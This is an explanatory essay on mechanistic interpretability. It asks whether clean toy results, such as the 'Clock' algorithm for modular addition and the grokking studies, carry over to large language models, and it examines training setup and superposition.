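# Whether clean algorithmic case studies generalize to messy models

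## What a clean case study is, and the claims made from it

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computation its weights and activations carry out. Weights are the numbers that are adjusted during training and then stay fixed. Activations are the numbers the network computes for each input. Much of what researchers in the field understand best comes from clean case studies, in which they train a small "toy" network on one precisely defined task and then reverse-engineer it. The task is usually algorithmic, meaning that a short rule determines the correct output. One example is adding two numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and subtracting 113 if the sum reaches 113.

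A pretrained language model learns a much broader task, which is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over a large body of text. No short rule gives the right answer. Language models are also far larger. The toy network in the field's standard example has about 226,000 weights, going by its dimensions, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion. Researchers have explained a few toy networks almost completely, but people disagree about what that implies for language models, partly because they draw several different conclusions from it without distinguishing them.

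### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the networks at issue are transformers. A transformer looks up each input token in an embedding matrix, a table that holds one vector per token. That vector starts off the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that all later layers read from and add to. A layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one token position to another: each head works out how much weight to give to its own and every earlier position, and copies over a correspondingly weighted mix. The MLP is a layer of neurons that transforms each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (in the toy network, a function that turns negative numbers into zero) and multiplies by a second matrix. If h stands for the residual stream after a given layer, then

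h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output.

At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream at the last position into one score, or logit, for every possible answer, and the model outputs the answer with the highest score.

Because components only add to the stream, a researcher can ask what each one contributed. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. They usually test such a claim by ablation, which means removing or replacing an activation and seeing how the output changes. If the claim is right, ablating parts of the circuit should severely disrupt the behaviour, and ablating the rest of the network should have little effect on it.

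### Addition modulo 113

The standard example comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, 512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 numbers to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. The input was the two numbers followed by an equals sign, and the training set was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorized these pairs and generalized to the rest only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. Here it depended on weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

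Having got a network that added correctly, they asked how it did so. The answer resembles a clock face. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, who gave the algorithm its name, point out that everybody who can read a clock already does modular addition: a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. Put each number n on a circle at the angle wn, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The network then goes through these steps:

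1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). This sounds harder than it is, since the embedding is a lookup table and has only 113 values to store.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine them by the school identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output matrices give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), summed over a handful of frequencies k.

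A cosine is largest when its angle is a whole number of turns, so the score peaks where c equals a + b modulo 113.

A smaller modulus makes this easy to follow by hand. Take 7 instead of 113, with a = 5, b = 4 and k = 1, so that each step around the circle is 2π/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The cosine and sine for 5 are −0.22 and −0.97; for 4 they are −0.90 and −0.43. The identities give cos(w(a+b)) = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), which is −0.22, and in the same way sin(w(a+b)) = 0.97. Those are exactly the coordinates of the number 2 on the circle. Nothing had to subtract 7 from 9, because going past a full turn does it automatically. The scores for all seven candidates, with a second frequency added, are:

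| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The right answer scores 0.38 higher than its neighbours with one frequency and 1.60 higher with two. This wider margin is the reason for using several frequencies, and it matters far more modulo 113, where the points sit close together. At frequency k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998 out of 1, but at k = 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the scores rules it out.

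### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues supported this account with several tests, each of which could have failed. They applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to the embedding matrix. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any appreciable size, and the rest of the network used five of those (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The matrix that maps the neurons to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, with a remainder under 0.55% of the matrix's size.

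They then checked what the neurons feed into those ten directions. For k = 42, one direction received 64.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 68.5 sin(wa)sin(wb), which is the addition identity with slightly uneven coefficients. Across all ten, the single term predicted by the identities accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation. For 433 of the 512 neurons, one frequency explained more than 85% of what the neuron did.

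The ablations seem to me the most persuasive part.

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores sharply raised the loss (the measure of error), while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. A rough approximation normally performs worse than the network it approximates, so this improvement suggests that the discarded part was mostly noise. Repeating these ablations during training gave two measures of progress, restricted and excluded loss. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between runs.

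Few results about the inside of a neural network are this well supported. Anyone can test the account on every possible input. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) showed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the algorithm is a special case of a method for composing the elements of any finite group (a set with a well-behaved rule for combining two members into a third). Two of the three also worked on the original paper, so Zhong and colleagues provide more independent confirmation. They trained their own transformers on addition modulo 59 and found the Clock again. *The Discrete-Log Clock*, a paper from June 2026, still describes the algorithm for modular addition as "fully reverse-engineered".

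That confidence applies to particular networks more than to modular addition in general. When Zhong and colleagues held the attention weights constant, the network learned a different procedure, which they named the Pizza. It averages the two embedding vectors and works out which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. Its scores carry an extra factor, |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, so they favor the correct answer less strongly for some pairs than for others with the same sum. Circle by circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in that network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that both procedures are versions of one more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Accounts of the neurons also differ somewhat. *On the geometry and topology of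 representations* (2025) cites later work that fits the first-layer neurons best with plain sines and cosines, without the products that Nanda and colleagues found.

### What made it easy

The researchers knew the rule, and so the right answer to every input, before they looked inside the network. The field calls such independent knowledge, either of the rule behind the training labels or of the algorithm the network runs, ground truth. Knowing the rule also helps in choosing a tool, because modular addition is rotation and Fourier transforms are made for rotation. The choice is less obvious for multiplication modulo 113. Under the Fourier transform that suits addition, networks trained on multiplication appear to use all frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* uses the transform that suits multiplication instead, and the embedding becomes sparse. Even with a known rule, the work was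 slow. Nanda told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that he stared at the weights for a week and a half before he saw the algorithm, and needed another week or two to refine it.

The problem also had only one layer, three token positions and ten directions that mattered, few enough for a person to inspect them all. Five circles need ten dimensions and the residual stream had 128, so the network did not need superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions and the features interfere with each other.

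Finally, the structure was crisp, with each frequency either plainly in use or close to zero, which left little room for argument about where the algorithm stopped. There was no such natural cutoff when Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the attention heads that matter when GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, adds two numbers. Patching in 17 of its 448 heads recovered 80% of the effect of patching in all of them, and 20 heads recovered 83.9%. They settled on 20, which is a reasonable choice.

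### Three claims

Someone who cites the modular addition result to support work on language models may mean that the same mechanism occurs in large models, that the same methods work on them, or that they are about as understandable as the small model. Each of these claims could be true while the others are false.

The claim about mechanisms is called universality, and Chughtai and colleagues treated it as the condition for lessons from small models to transfer. They distinguished a strong form, in which similarly trained networks learn the same circuits, from a weak form, in which the networks share principles but the details are arbitrary. They found evidence for only the weak form in their small networks, so we shouldn't expect a language model to contain a copy of any particular toy circuit.

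It is unclear what would count as the same circuit in two models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five respects in which circuits might correspond: what they do, where they sit, when in training they form, how they connect to other components, and which region of weight space they occupy. He tried this out on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in four sizes of the Pythia language models with nine random seeds each. The heads formed at very similar times, after about two billion tokens, but their positions varied much more, so a match in one respect does not guarantee a match in another.

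Evidence for the claim about mechanisms has to be causal and come from inside a pretrained model. Kantamneni and Tegmark provide some for GPT-J, which they found represents a number as a helix, a straight line combined with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. To test whether the model uses the helix, they ran it on an addition problem with the wrong first number, then replaced the activation for that number with the helix fitted to the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the full activation for the right number and 3.09 for a polynomial fit of comparable size. They conclude that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all add with a form of the Clock.

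This is a real success for the toy result, and Nanda had said on AXRP two years earlier that finding his algorithm in language models would be strong evidence in favour of toy models. But the match is of the weak kind. The periods follow the decimal system, the line has no counterpart in the toy network, and a circle for the answer is not enough to identify the Clock, since the Pizza produces one too. The helix also did worse than a generic statistical fit on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving a simple equation. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and colleagues found this year that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August with the same base-10 machinery it uses for ordinary sums, whereas a reader of the toy result might have guessed at a separate twelve-step circle for months.

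A shared mechanism is not enough to support the claim about methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark also used the Fourier transform, but they established their helix mainly by fitting and replacing activations, whereas Nanda and colleagues read much of their algorithm directly off the weights. Conversely, a method may work well on a model that has nothing like a Clock in it. Supporting the claim requires a record of applying the method to pretrained models where the answer can be checked independently, with the failures counted. Nanda and colleagues were modest on this point. Their analysis took a lot of manual effort, their measures of progress applied to small networks on one task, and they thought larger models would probably require automated methods.

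The claim about understandability is the most ambitious, and single examples provide little evidence for it. Addition is one of a vast number of behaviours, and researchers choose it partly because they expect it to be tidy. Testing the claim requires knowing how much of what a model does has an explanation, how good the explanations are, and how much labour each one takes. Nanda and colleagues left open whether human-understandable explanations exist for everything a large model does. They sketched three possible futures. In the first, interpretability scales to large models and the same style of analysis applies. In the second, it recovers only fragments of large models, and full explanations of small models help researchers understand the fragments. In the third, no understandable mechanisms emerge, and only automated or task-independent measures remain useful. They found the second relatively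 plausible and gave the example of the induction head, an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. Researchers first found it in two-layer models without MLPs and then, as Nanda recounted on AXRP, in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters.

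## Check the training setup: weight decay, small datasets and long training

The modular addition network learned the Clock under conditions very different from those used to train language models. Nanda and colleagues trained it on all of its roughly 3,830 examples at every step for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data), with a strong weight decay of 1. If these choices helped make the solution so tidy, models trained differently may not learn a similar one.

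### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues traced how the Clock developed by repeating their ablations at earlier stages of training, either keeping only the five frequencies or removing them. In their main run, training had three phases.

During the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized the training pairs. The training loss fell even with the five frequencies removed, so the network was getting those pairs right without relying on the frequencies.

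The circuit formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while the training and test loss stayed flat. Over that period, removing the five frequencies hurt performance more and more, the loss with only those frequencies started to fall, and the weights shrank. The network was gradually switching from memorized answers to the Clock on the training pairs.

Cleanup followed, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000. The weights shrank sharply, the memorizing components disappeared and the test loss dropped. Test accuracy therefore jumped after the general mechanism had formed, once the memorized answers had stopped interfering with it. The four other networks also finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but their later phases came at different times.

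In PyTorch's version of the optimizer that Nanda and colleagues used, weight decay multiplies every weight at each step by 1 minus the learning rate times the decay setting. With their settings, this multiplier is 0.999. If the training loss does nothing to maintain a weight, the weight halves in about 693 steps, and after the 4,600 steps of cleanup it is 1% of its size at the start of cleanup. This largely explains why each frequency was either clearly in use or close to zero.

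### Why weight decay favours the general solution

It is odd that a network that already gets every training pair right should change its method. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain it by what each method costs in weights. Their argument goes like this:

1. Even with every training answer right, the network can lower its loss by scaling up its scores, because the loss rewards confidence. Larger scores normally take larger weights.
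2. Weight decay pulls the other way. The total loss is the ordinary loss plus αP²/2, where P is the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and α is the strength of the decay. Training settles where the two forces balance.
3. Suppose the network contains two circuits that both fit the training data. The one that gets larger scores out of the same norm is more *efficient*, and it ends up stronger.
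4. A memorizing circuit must store something for nearly every training pair, so the norm it needs grows with the dataset. A general circuit handles new pairs without changing, so its norm stays the same.
5. At some critical dataset size, the two circuits are equally efficient. Below it weight decay favours memorizing, and above it weight decay favours the general circuit.

In an example with invented numbers, a memorizing circuit needs one unit of squared norm per training pair to give each right answer a comfortable lead, while a general circuit needs 900 units regardless of the number of pairs.

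| Training pairs | Squared norm, memorizing | Squared norm, general | Cheaper circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 900 | Memorizing |
| 900 | 900 | 900 | Neither |
| 3,600 | 3,600 | 900 | General |

The critical size is 900 pairs. Making weight decay ten times stronger multiplies both penalties by ten and does not move the crossover, so the theory predicts that the critical size does not depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as there is some.

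A delay requires the general circuit to be slower to learn as well as more efficient. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two competing lookup tables, one general and one memorizing. They saw grokking when the general table was both more efficient and slower to learn. When they made it less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when both tables learned equally fast, the test loss fell along with the training loss. They left open why general circuits are slower to learn in real networks.

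They then tested the theory on one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. To isolate memorization, they trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorized. As the dataset grew, these networks needed a larger norm to produce the same scores, while networks with only the general circuit did not. Results varied a lot between random seeds, and the most efficient memorizing circuits were more efficient than the general ones.

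The theory also predicted that a grokked network should go back to memorizing if training continues on a subset smaller than the critical size. Nobody had reported this effect before Varma and colleagues observed it. They called it *ungrokking* and reproduced it on other algorithmic tasks. Test accuracy went from high to near zero over a narrow range of subset sizes, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay nearly overlapped.

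Their evidence for *semi-grokking*, a delayed improvement that stops partway, is weaker. The theory allows it near the critical dataset size but does not require it. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six clearly semi-grokked. The run they show reached 83% test accuracy. Many other networks stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. The researchers guess that several of the six would also have generalized fully with more training.

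I find ungrokking the most convincing of these results because it reverses a network's behaviour by removing data, without adding anything new to learn. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents the competition between two circuits as an explanation of grokking. But the explanation's biggest limitation, as Varma and colleagues made clear, is that networks sometimes grok without weight decay.

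### Other accounts of the delay

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, emphasize the weight norm at which training starts. They plotted the best achievable loss at each norm. The training loss was L-shaped, high at small norms and then flat near zero, while the test loss was U-shaped, lowest at an intermediate norm. A network that starts with too large a norm therefore quickly fits the training data, but generalizes only after weight decay, or some weaker implicit pressure, reduces its norm to the intermediate region. This takes a time of about ln(w₀/w_c)/γ, where w₀ is the starting norm, w_c is the norm at which the network generalizes and γ is the weight decay. A network that starts at twice w_c takes 23 units of time at γ = 0.03, but only 0.7 at γ = 1.

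They used this account to produce grokking on ordinary data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, they cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the initial weights, and the network generalized long after it had fitted the data. On 1,000 film reviews, with initial weights six times the usual size, the network fitted the data within 100 steps but did not start to generalize until about step 1,000. With the full set of reviews, the training and test curves had similar shapes, so there was no grokking. They also nearly eliminated grokking on an algorithmic task by keeping the weight norm small throughout training.

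These results fit fairly well with circuit efficiency. Varma and colleagues interpret the large initial weights as one way to delay the general circuit's formation, though they think something else delays it in modular addition.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) is harder to reconcile with the idea that the weights must shrink. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues attribute the usual failure of networks to grok without weight decay partly to rounding. The loss turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum. Once a network gets every training pair right, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to scale up all the scores, which changes no answers. The right answer's score eventually gets so far ahead that rounding removes the others from the sum. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, a rival that trails by 17 points contributes e⁻¹⁷, or about 0.00000004,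 relative to the right answer's 1, and adding the two gives exactly 1. The computed loss is then zero, the gradient for the right answer disappears, and learning stops before the network has generalized.

They tested this by replacing the exponential with a function that grows linearly. Networks then grokked without weight decay on tasks including modular addition, while their weight norm rose substantially. A second fix, an optimizer that discards the part of each update that only rescales the weights, removed the delay altogether. With it, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached perfect test accuracy within 400 steps. On this view, weight decay works because it counteracts the same useless rescaling.

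Their simplest experiment is also their strongest evidence that grokking is not inherent to modular addition. Researchers normally feed each number to the network as a list of 113 entries, one of them 1 and the rest 0. When Prieto and colleagues instead used a random string of 14 binary digits for each number, memorizing became harder, and training and test accuracy rose together without regularization (measures such as weight decay that discourage overfitting).

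So weight decay is not necessary for generalization. It could still affect how easy the resulting network is to interpret, but accuracy curves can't show whether it does.

### How pretraining differs

Google Research's *Do machine learning models memorize or generalize?*, an introduction to grokking for a wider audience, opens with the question of whether larger models also suddenly generalize after longer training. The training conditions give some reason to doubt that they do.

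| | Modular addition network | Language-model pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all possible inputs seen | 30% of 12,769 pairs | A vanishing fraction of possible texts |
| Passes over the data | 40,000 | About one |
| Weight decay | 1 | 0.1 for GPT-3 |
| Number of tasks | One | Many at once, such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic |

The weight decay settings are not directly comparable, because their effect also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Weight decay may also serve different purposes. According to work by D'Angelo and others, cited by Prieto and colleagues, weight decay in modern training raises the effective learning rate and helps language models avoid rounding problems.

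The number of passes over the training data probably matters more. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add five-digit numbers, drawing new pairs at every step. There are ten billion such pairs, so the network almost never saw one twice. It did not grok; training and test loss fell together, with small bumps as it learned each digit of the answer. When it was restricted to 700 fixed examples, it grokked. They found the same pattern when the task was to predict repeated sequences. With fresh data, the loss dropped sharply when induction heads formed, but the network went through an earlier period of memorization only when it was trained on 512 fixed examples.

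Pretraining looks more like the fresh-data case. A language model can still acquire a circuit abruptly, but we shouldn't assume that it first memorizes and then removes the memorized solution.

The number of tasks is a particular problem for the efficiency argument. Varma and colleagues say the argument relies on two clusters of circuits, one learned quickly but inefficient and the other learned slowly but efficient, with nothing in between. In a language model they expect many families of circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies, so there is no reason to expect a single clean switch. They think efficiency still plays a role there, and point to a finding by Singh and others about induction heads. Without weight decay, models later stopped relying on these heads and used information stored in the weights instead, but with weight decay the heads' contribution remained strong.

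### Looking for grokking during pretraining

Ang Lv and others examined a transformer with 162 million parameters, but only on a copying task. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, later looked for grokking in OLMoE, a language model with seven billion parameters whose developers released checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). They used ten evenly spaced checkpoints and four domains (mathematics, code, common sense and specialist science), with 10,000 pretraining samples and 10,000 benchmark questions for each domain.

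Since training loss and benchmark accuracy measure different things, they had to redefine grokking. A pretraining sample counted as memorized once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. They measured generalization by accuracy on the benchmark questions, after lightly tuning each checkpoint to follow instructions. They then grouped samples by when the model memorized them and questions by when the model began to answer them consistently correctly, and paired the groups by text similarity.

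The model memorized different samples at different times, and accuracy in each domain began to rise steadily only after it had memorized enough of them. Mathematics and code required many more memorized samples than the other two domains. In the pairs of groups plotted for mathematics, accuracy rose sharply some time after the training loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for samples memorized later. The paper calls this local grokking because the change did not happen across the whole model at once.

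They also examined how OLMoE processes samples internally. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many alternative MLPs ("experts") and selects a few for each token. After the loss on a group of samples had levelled off, the model's choices of experts for different samples became more alike, especially in the early layers, but less alike in the last layer. The measure of how much these choices differed correlated with test accuracy at between −0.93 and −0.98 in the four domains, whereas training loss correlated with test accuracy at between −0.07 and 0.79.

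I would not put much weight on the word "grokking" here. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in near single-pass training, the loss on a sample may settle before the model has reached that sample. In the modular addition experiments, good performance on unseen examples is called generalization. The leaps in accuracy also come partly from the grouping, because if a group consists of questions that the model answers correctly from a certain checkpoint onwards, its accuracy has to jump around that checkpoint. The real finding is therefore the length of the delay, which depends on which text Li and colleagues paired with which questions. The correlations rest on at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate strongly.

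The study supports the claim that a language model's abilities and internal routing keep changing after its loss on particular text has flattened. Nanda and colleagues found a memorizing circuit, a general circuit and a shift from one to the other in their small network, but this study does not identify any of these.

### What to ask of a clean result

The useful test is whether the result would still hold with different regularization, dataset size or training length. The modular addition network is a good case for this test because Nanda and colleagues varied all three to some extent.

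Regularization made the biggest difference. Without weight decay, the network never generalized and the Clock did not begin to form. The network also failed to generalize under a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. It did generalize with dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step, but its embedding was no longer concentrated on a few frequencies. With 20% dropout, the networks got about 99.6% of the test pairs right, yet the Clock formula accounted for only 71% to 74% of the variation in their scores, compared with 95% in the main network. With 50% dropout, it accounted for 86% to 89%. Nanda and colleagues suspect that these networks needed more training and that dropout forces a network to keep redundant copies of its computation. Either way, the explanation was much less complete even though the task and architecture were the same and accuracy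 was close to perfect.

The dataset's size affected whether the network grokked more than it affected which algorithm it learned. With 10% or 20% of the pairs, the network did not generalize within 40,000 epochs. With 30% to 50% it grokked, and with 60% or more it generalized at once. The networks that skipped grokking still learned the Clock, so the tidy solution does not depend on a long delay. The formula explained at least 96% of the variation in the scores for three of the four networks trained on 60% to 90% of the pairs, and 64% for the fourth.

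These thresholds do not carry over to other setups. Modulo 401, networks trained on 20% of the pairs generalized immediately, networks trained on 10% never generalized, and no setting of weight decay produced grokking with 30%. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, trained an image generator to draw the answer to sums modulo 23, and it grokked even with 90% of the pairs in its training set. It also represented the numbers as periodic waves and combined them using the trigonometric addition identities, which is evidence that the algorithm depends less on the training setup than the delay before generalization does.

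Readers most easily overlook training length, because papers usually analyse the final network. If Nanda and colleagues had stopped at epoch 9,000, their network would have done badly on unseen pairs. It would also have been much harder to interpret, because it would have contained most of the Clock with its memorized answers still on top. A language model at the end of pretraining has had one pass over its data and may well be in a similar intermediate state for many of its abilities, so an analysis of a network trained long past that point is weak evidence about how easy the language model will be to interpret.

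## Check for spare capacity: superposition in small and large networks

The modular addition network also had much more capacity than it needed, so it could do without superposition. Superposition causes interference because the features' directions have to overlap, so a reading of one feature picks up part of the others. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) write in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that superposition seems to pose a serious challenge to interpreting current AI systems. If toy networks are readable mainly because they have spare capacity, they are weak evidence about models without it.

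### Storing more features than there are dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a very small network in which they could watch superposition appear. Its input is a list x of n artificial features. Each one is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into m numbers, h = Wx, with m smaller than n. The network then tries to reconstruct the list:

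x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction for feature i, b is a list of learned constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The loss multiplies the squared error on each feature by that feature's importance, which the researchers choose.

Without the ReLU, the network does best by keeping the m most important features and dropping the rest. With the ReLU, it does the same when every feature is always on. When features are sparser, it also stores some of the others by letting directions overlap, and this overlap starts among the less important features. Storing an extra feature lowers the loss because the network can reconstruct it, but raises the loss through interference. Sparsity makes interference rarer, and the ReLU removes some of what remains.

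Three equally important features can be represented in two dimensions by directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is on, with a value of 0.8, then h = (0.8, 0). Multiplying by Wᵀ gives 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4, and the ReLU turns the two negative numbers into zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. If the first two features are on, with values of 0.8 and 0.6, the network computes 0.5, 0.2 and −0.7 and outputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which is too low for both. If all three are on with equal values, h is zero. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that no decoder of any kind could then tell the input from one with every feature off.

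The alternative is to give two of the features a dimension each and always guess the average for the third. The better choice depends on how often the features are on. The table gives the average squared error, summed over the three features, when they are independent and b is zero in the shared arrangement.

| Chance that each feature is on | Two stored cleanly, one dropped | Three sharing |
|---|---|---|
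| 100% | 0.083 | 0.500 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| 20% | 0.057 | 0.016 |
| 5% | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00004 |

The two arrangements are equally good when each feature is on about 49% of the time, and sharing quickly becomes much better below that. But even when each feature is on only 5% of the time, dropping the third feature is better than this shared arrangement if that feature is less than about 4% as important as the other two.

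When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, the network either ignored the second feature, stored it in the opposite direction to the first, or gave it the whole dimension. The outcome changed abruptly as they varied sparsity and importance. They also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity, the features came in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so each used about half a dimension.

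To measure how much of a dimension a feature gets, they divided the squared length of its direction by the sum of the squared projections of all the features, including that one, onto that direction. In the example above, this gives 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds of a dimension for each of the three features, which adds up to the two dimensions available. They suspected that the neat geometry was partly peculiar to their model, and thought it very unclear what would generalize to real networks. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, have since derived bounds on the loss that corroborate some of these findings when features are very sparse, though again for small artificial networks.

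### Neurons with several meanings

Elhage and colleagues offered superposition as an explanation of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties of the input. They noted that neurons in large language models seem to rarely correspond to one clean feature. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, however, because they can have other causes.

Rotation can make a neuron respond to several features without superposition. If two features sit on two neurons, one each, and both directions are turned by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Lecomte and others on networks with enough room for every feature to have its own dimension. In these networks, random starting weights can put several features on the same neuron, and some kinds of regularization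 or noise then keep them there.

The survey therefore defines features as being in superposition when their directions overlap and a single decoder can recover all of them to a stated accuracy. Checking this requires a list of the features, which researchers usually have for a toy network.

### How many features the networks hold

The modular addition network used 10 directions for its output, or 12 counting the sixth frequency in its embedding. Even if the last position held separate sines and cosines for a, b and a + b at all five main frequencies, they would need only 30 of the 128 dimensions. The MLP also had spare capacity. Among the neurons that Nanda and colleagues matched to a single frequency, there were about 87 per frequency on average, and 44 for k = 14.

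The simplest comparison is vocabulary size. The toy network's 113 numbers could each have had a direction perpendicular to all the others in 128 dimensions. Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, has 32,000 tokens and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be perpendicular, even before the stream holds anything about what the text means.

Nobody has a list of the other features in a language model, and the available estimates measure different things.

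| Network | Dimensions | Count | What the count measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 128 | 10 to 12 | Directions in use |
| Pythia-70M, one early MLP layer | About 500 | 5,600 or 10,000 | Features estimated from activations |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | Up to 40 million | Nearly perpendicular directions that would fit |

The Pythia estimate comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They calculated each direction's share p of the total activation over many inputs, then the entropy of these shares, H = −Σ p ln p. The effective number of features is e^H. Four directions with equal shares count as 4 features, while one direction with 70% and three with 10% each count as about 2.6. The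 paper gives two totals for the Pythia layer, 5,600 and 10,000, about 11 and 20 times the number of neurons. Either would mean heavy superposition. But the count depends on the dictionary's size and training, and Bereska and colleagues advise using it to compare networks measured in the same way. The same caution applies to the millions of features that Anthropic extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024.

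The figure for Llama comes from *Representational Capacity* (2026) and is an upper limit on the model's room for features, not an estimate of how much the model uses. It counts directions that overlap with each other by at most about 0.065. These overlaps add up, so in the worst case ten active features would shift the reading of an eleventh by 0.65. How much of the room a model can use therefore depends on how many features are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even if one fixed linear map has to read all of them back. But, as Shi and colleagues explain, the number of dimensions required grows nearly with the square of the number of features active at once.

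Some evidence for superposition in language models doesn't depend on a dictionary. In a 2025 paper on scaling laws, reviewed by Shi and colleagues, Liu and others argued from a toy model that under strong superposition, loss should fall in proportion to 1/m as the width m grows. In open-weight language models, they found that loss fell in proportion to 1/m^0.91, close to this prediction. But the match doesn't establish why the loss falls, because they treated tokens as the features and looked for superposition only in the matrix that produces the output scores.

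### Computing with shared neurons

A network that reads from ten perpendicular directions is easy to analyse, because a researcher can project the weights onto each direction to see how the network uses it. This is harder when features share dimensions, and theoretical work since 2024 gives an idea of how much sharing is possible.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows that storing m′ features can take as few as about log m′ neurons, but computing m′ new ones takes at least about √(m′ log m′). So n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. Ignoring constants, that is roughly 29,000 for 512 neurons, whereas the modular addition network used its 512 neurons to compute ten features. The limit applies to a network design that has to handle any task from a large family, so a network built for one task could exceed it.

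Hänni and colleagues built a network that computes the logical AND of every pair of m features with far fewer neurons than pairs. According to Shi and colleagues, each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are on. Averaging the neurons connected to both features 3 and 8 shows whether both are on. Other features sometimes activate the same neurons, but if few features are on at once, the average is still nearly right.

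A researcher who inspected one neuron of such a network would see a random collection of inputs and would find no sign of the tidy task in the weights. This supports the idea that superposition could prevent researchers from reading a network the way they read toy networks. But the proof applies to extremely large networks. One version needs a number of neurons proportional to the eighth power of log m, and for a million features that power alone is about 25 billion. The proof also shows only that these weights exist, not that training finds them.

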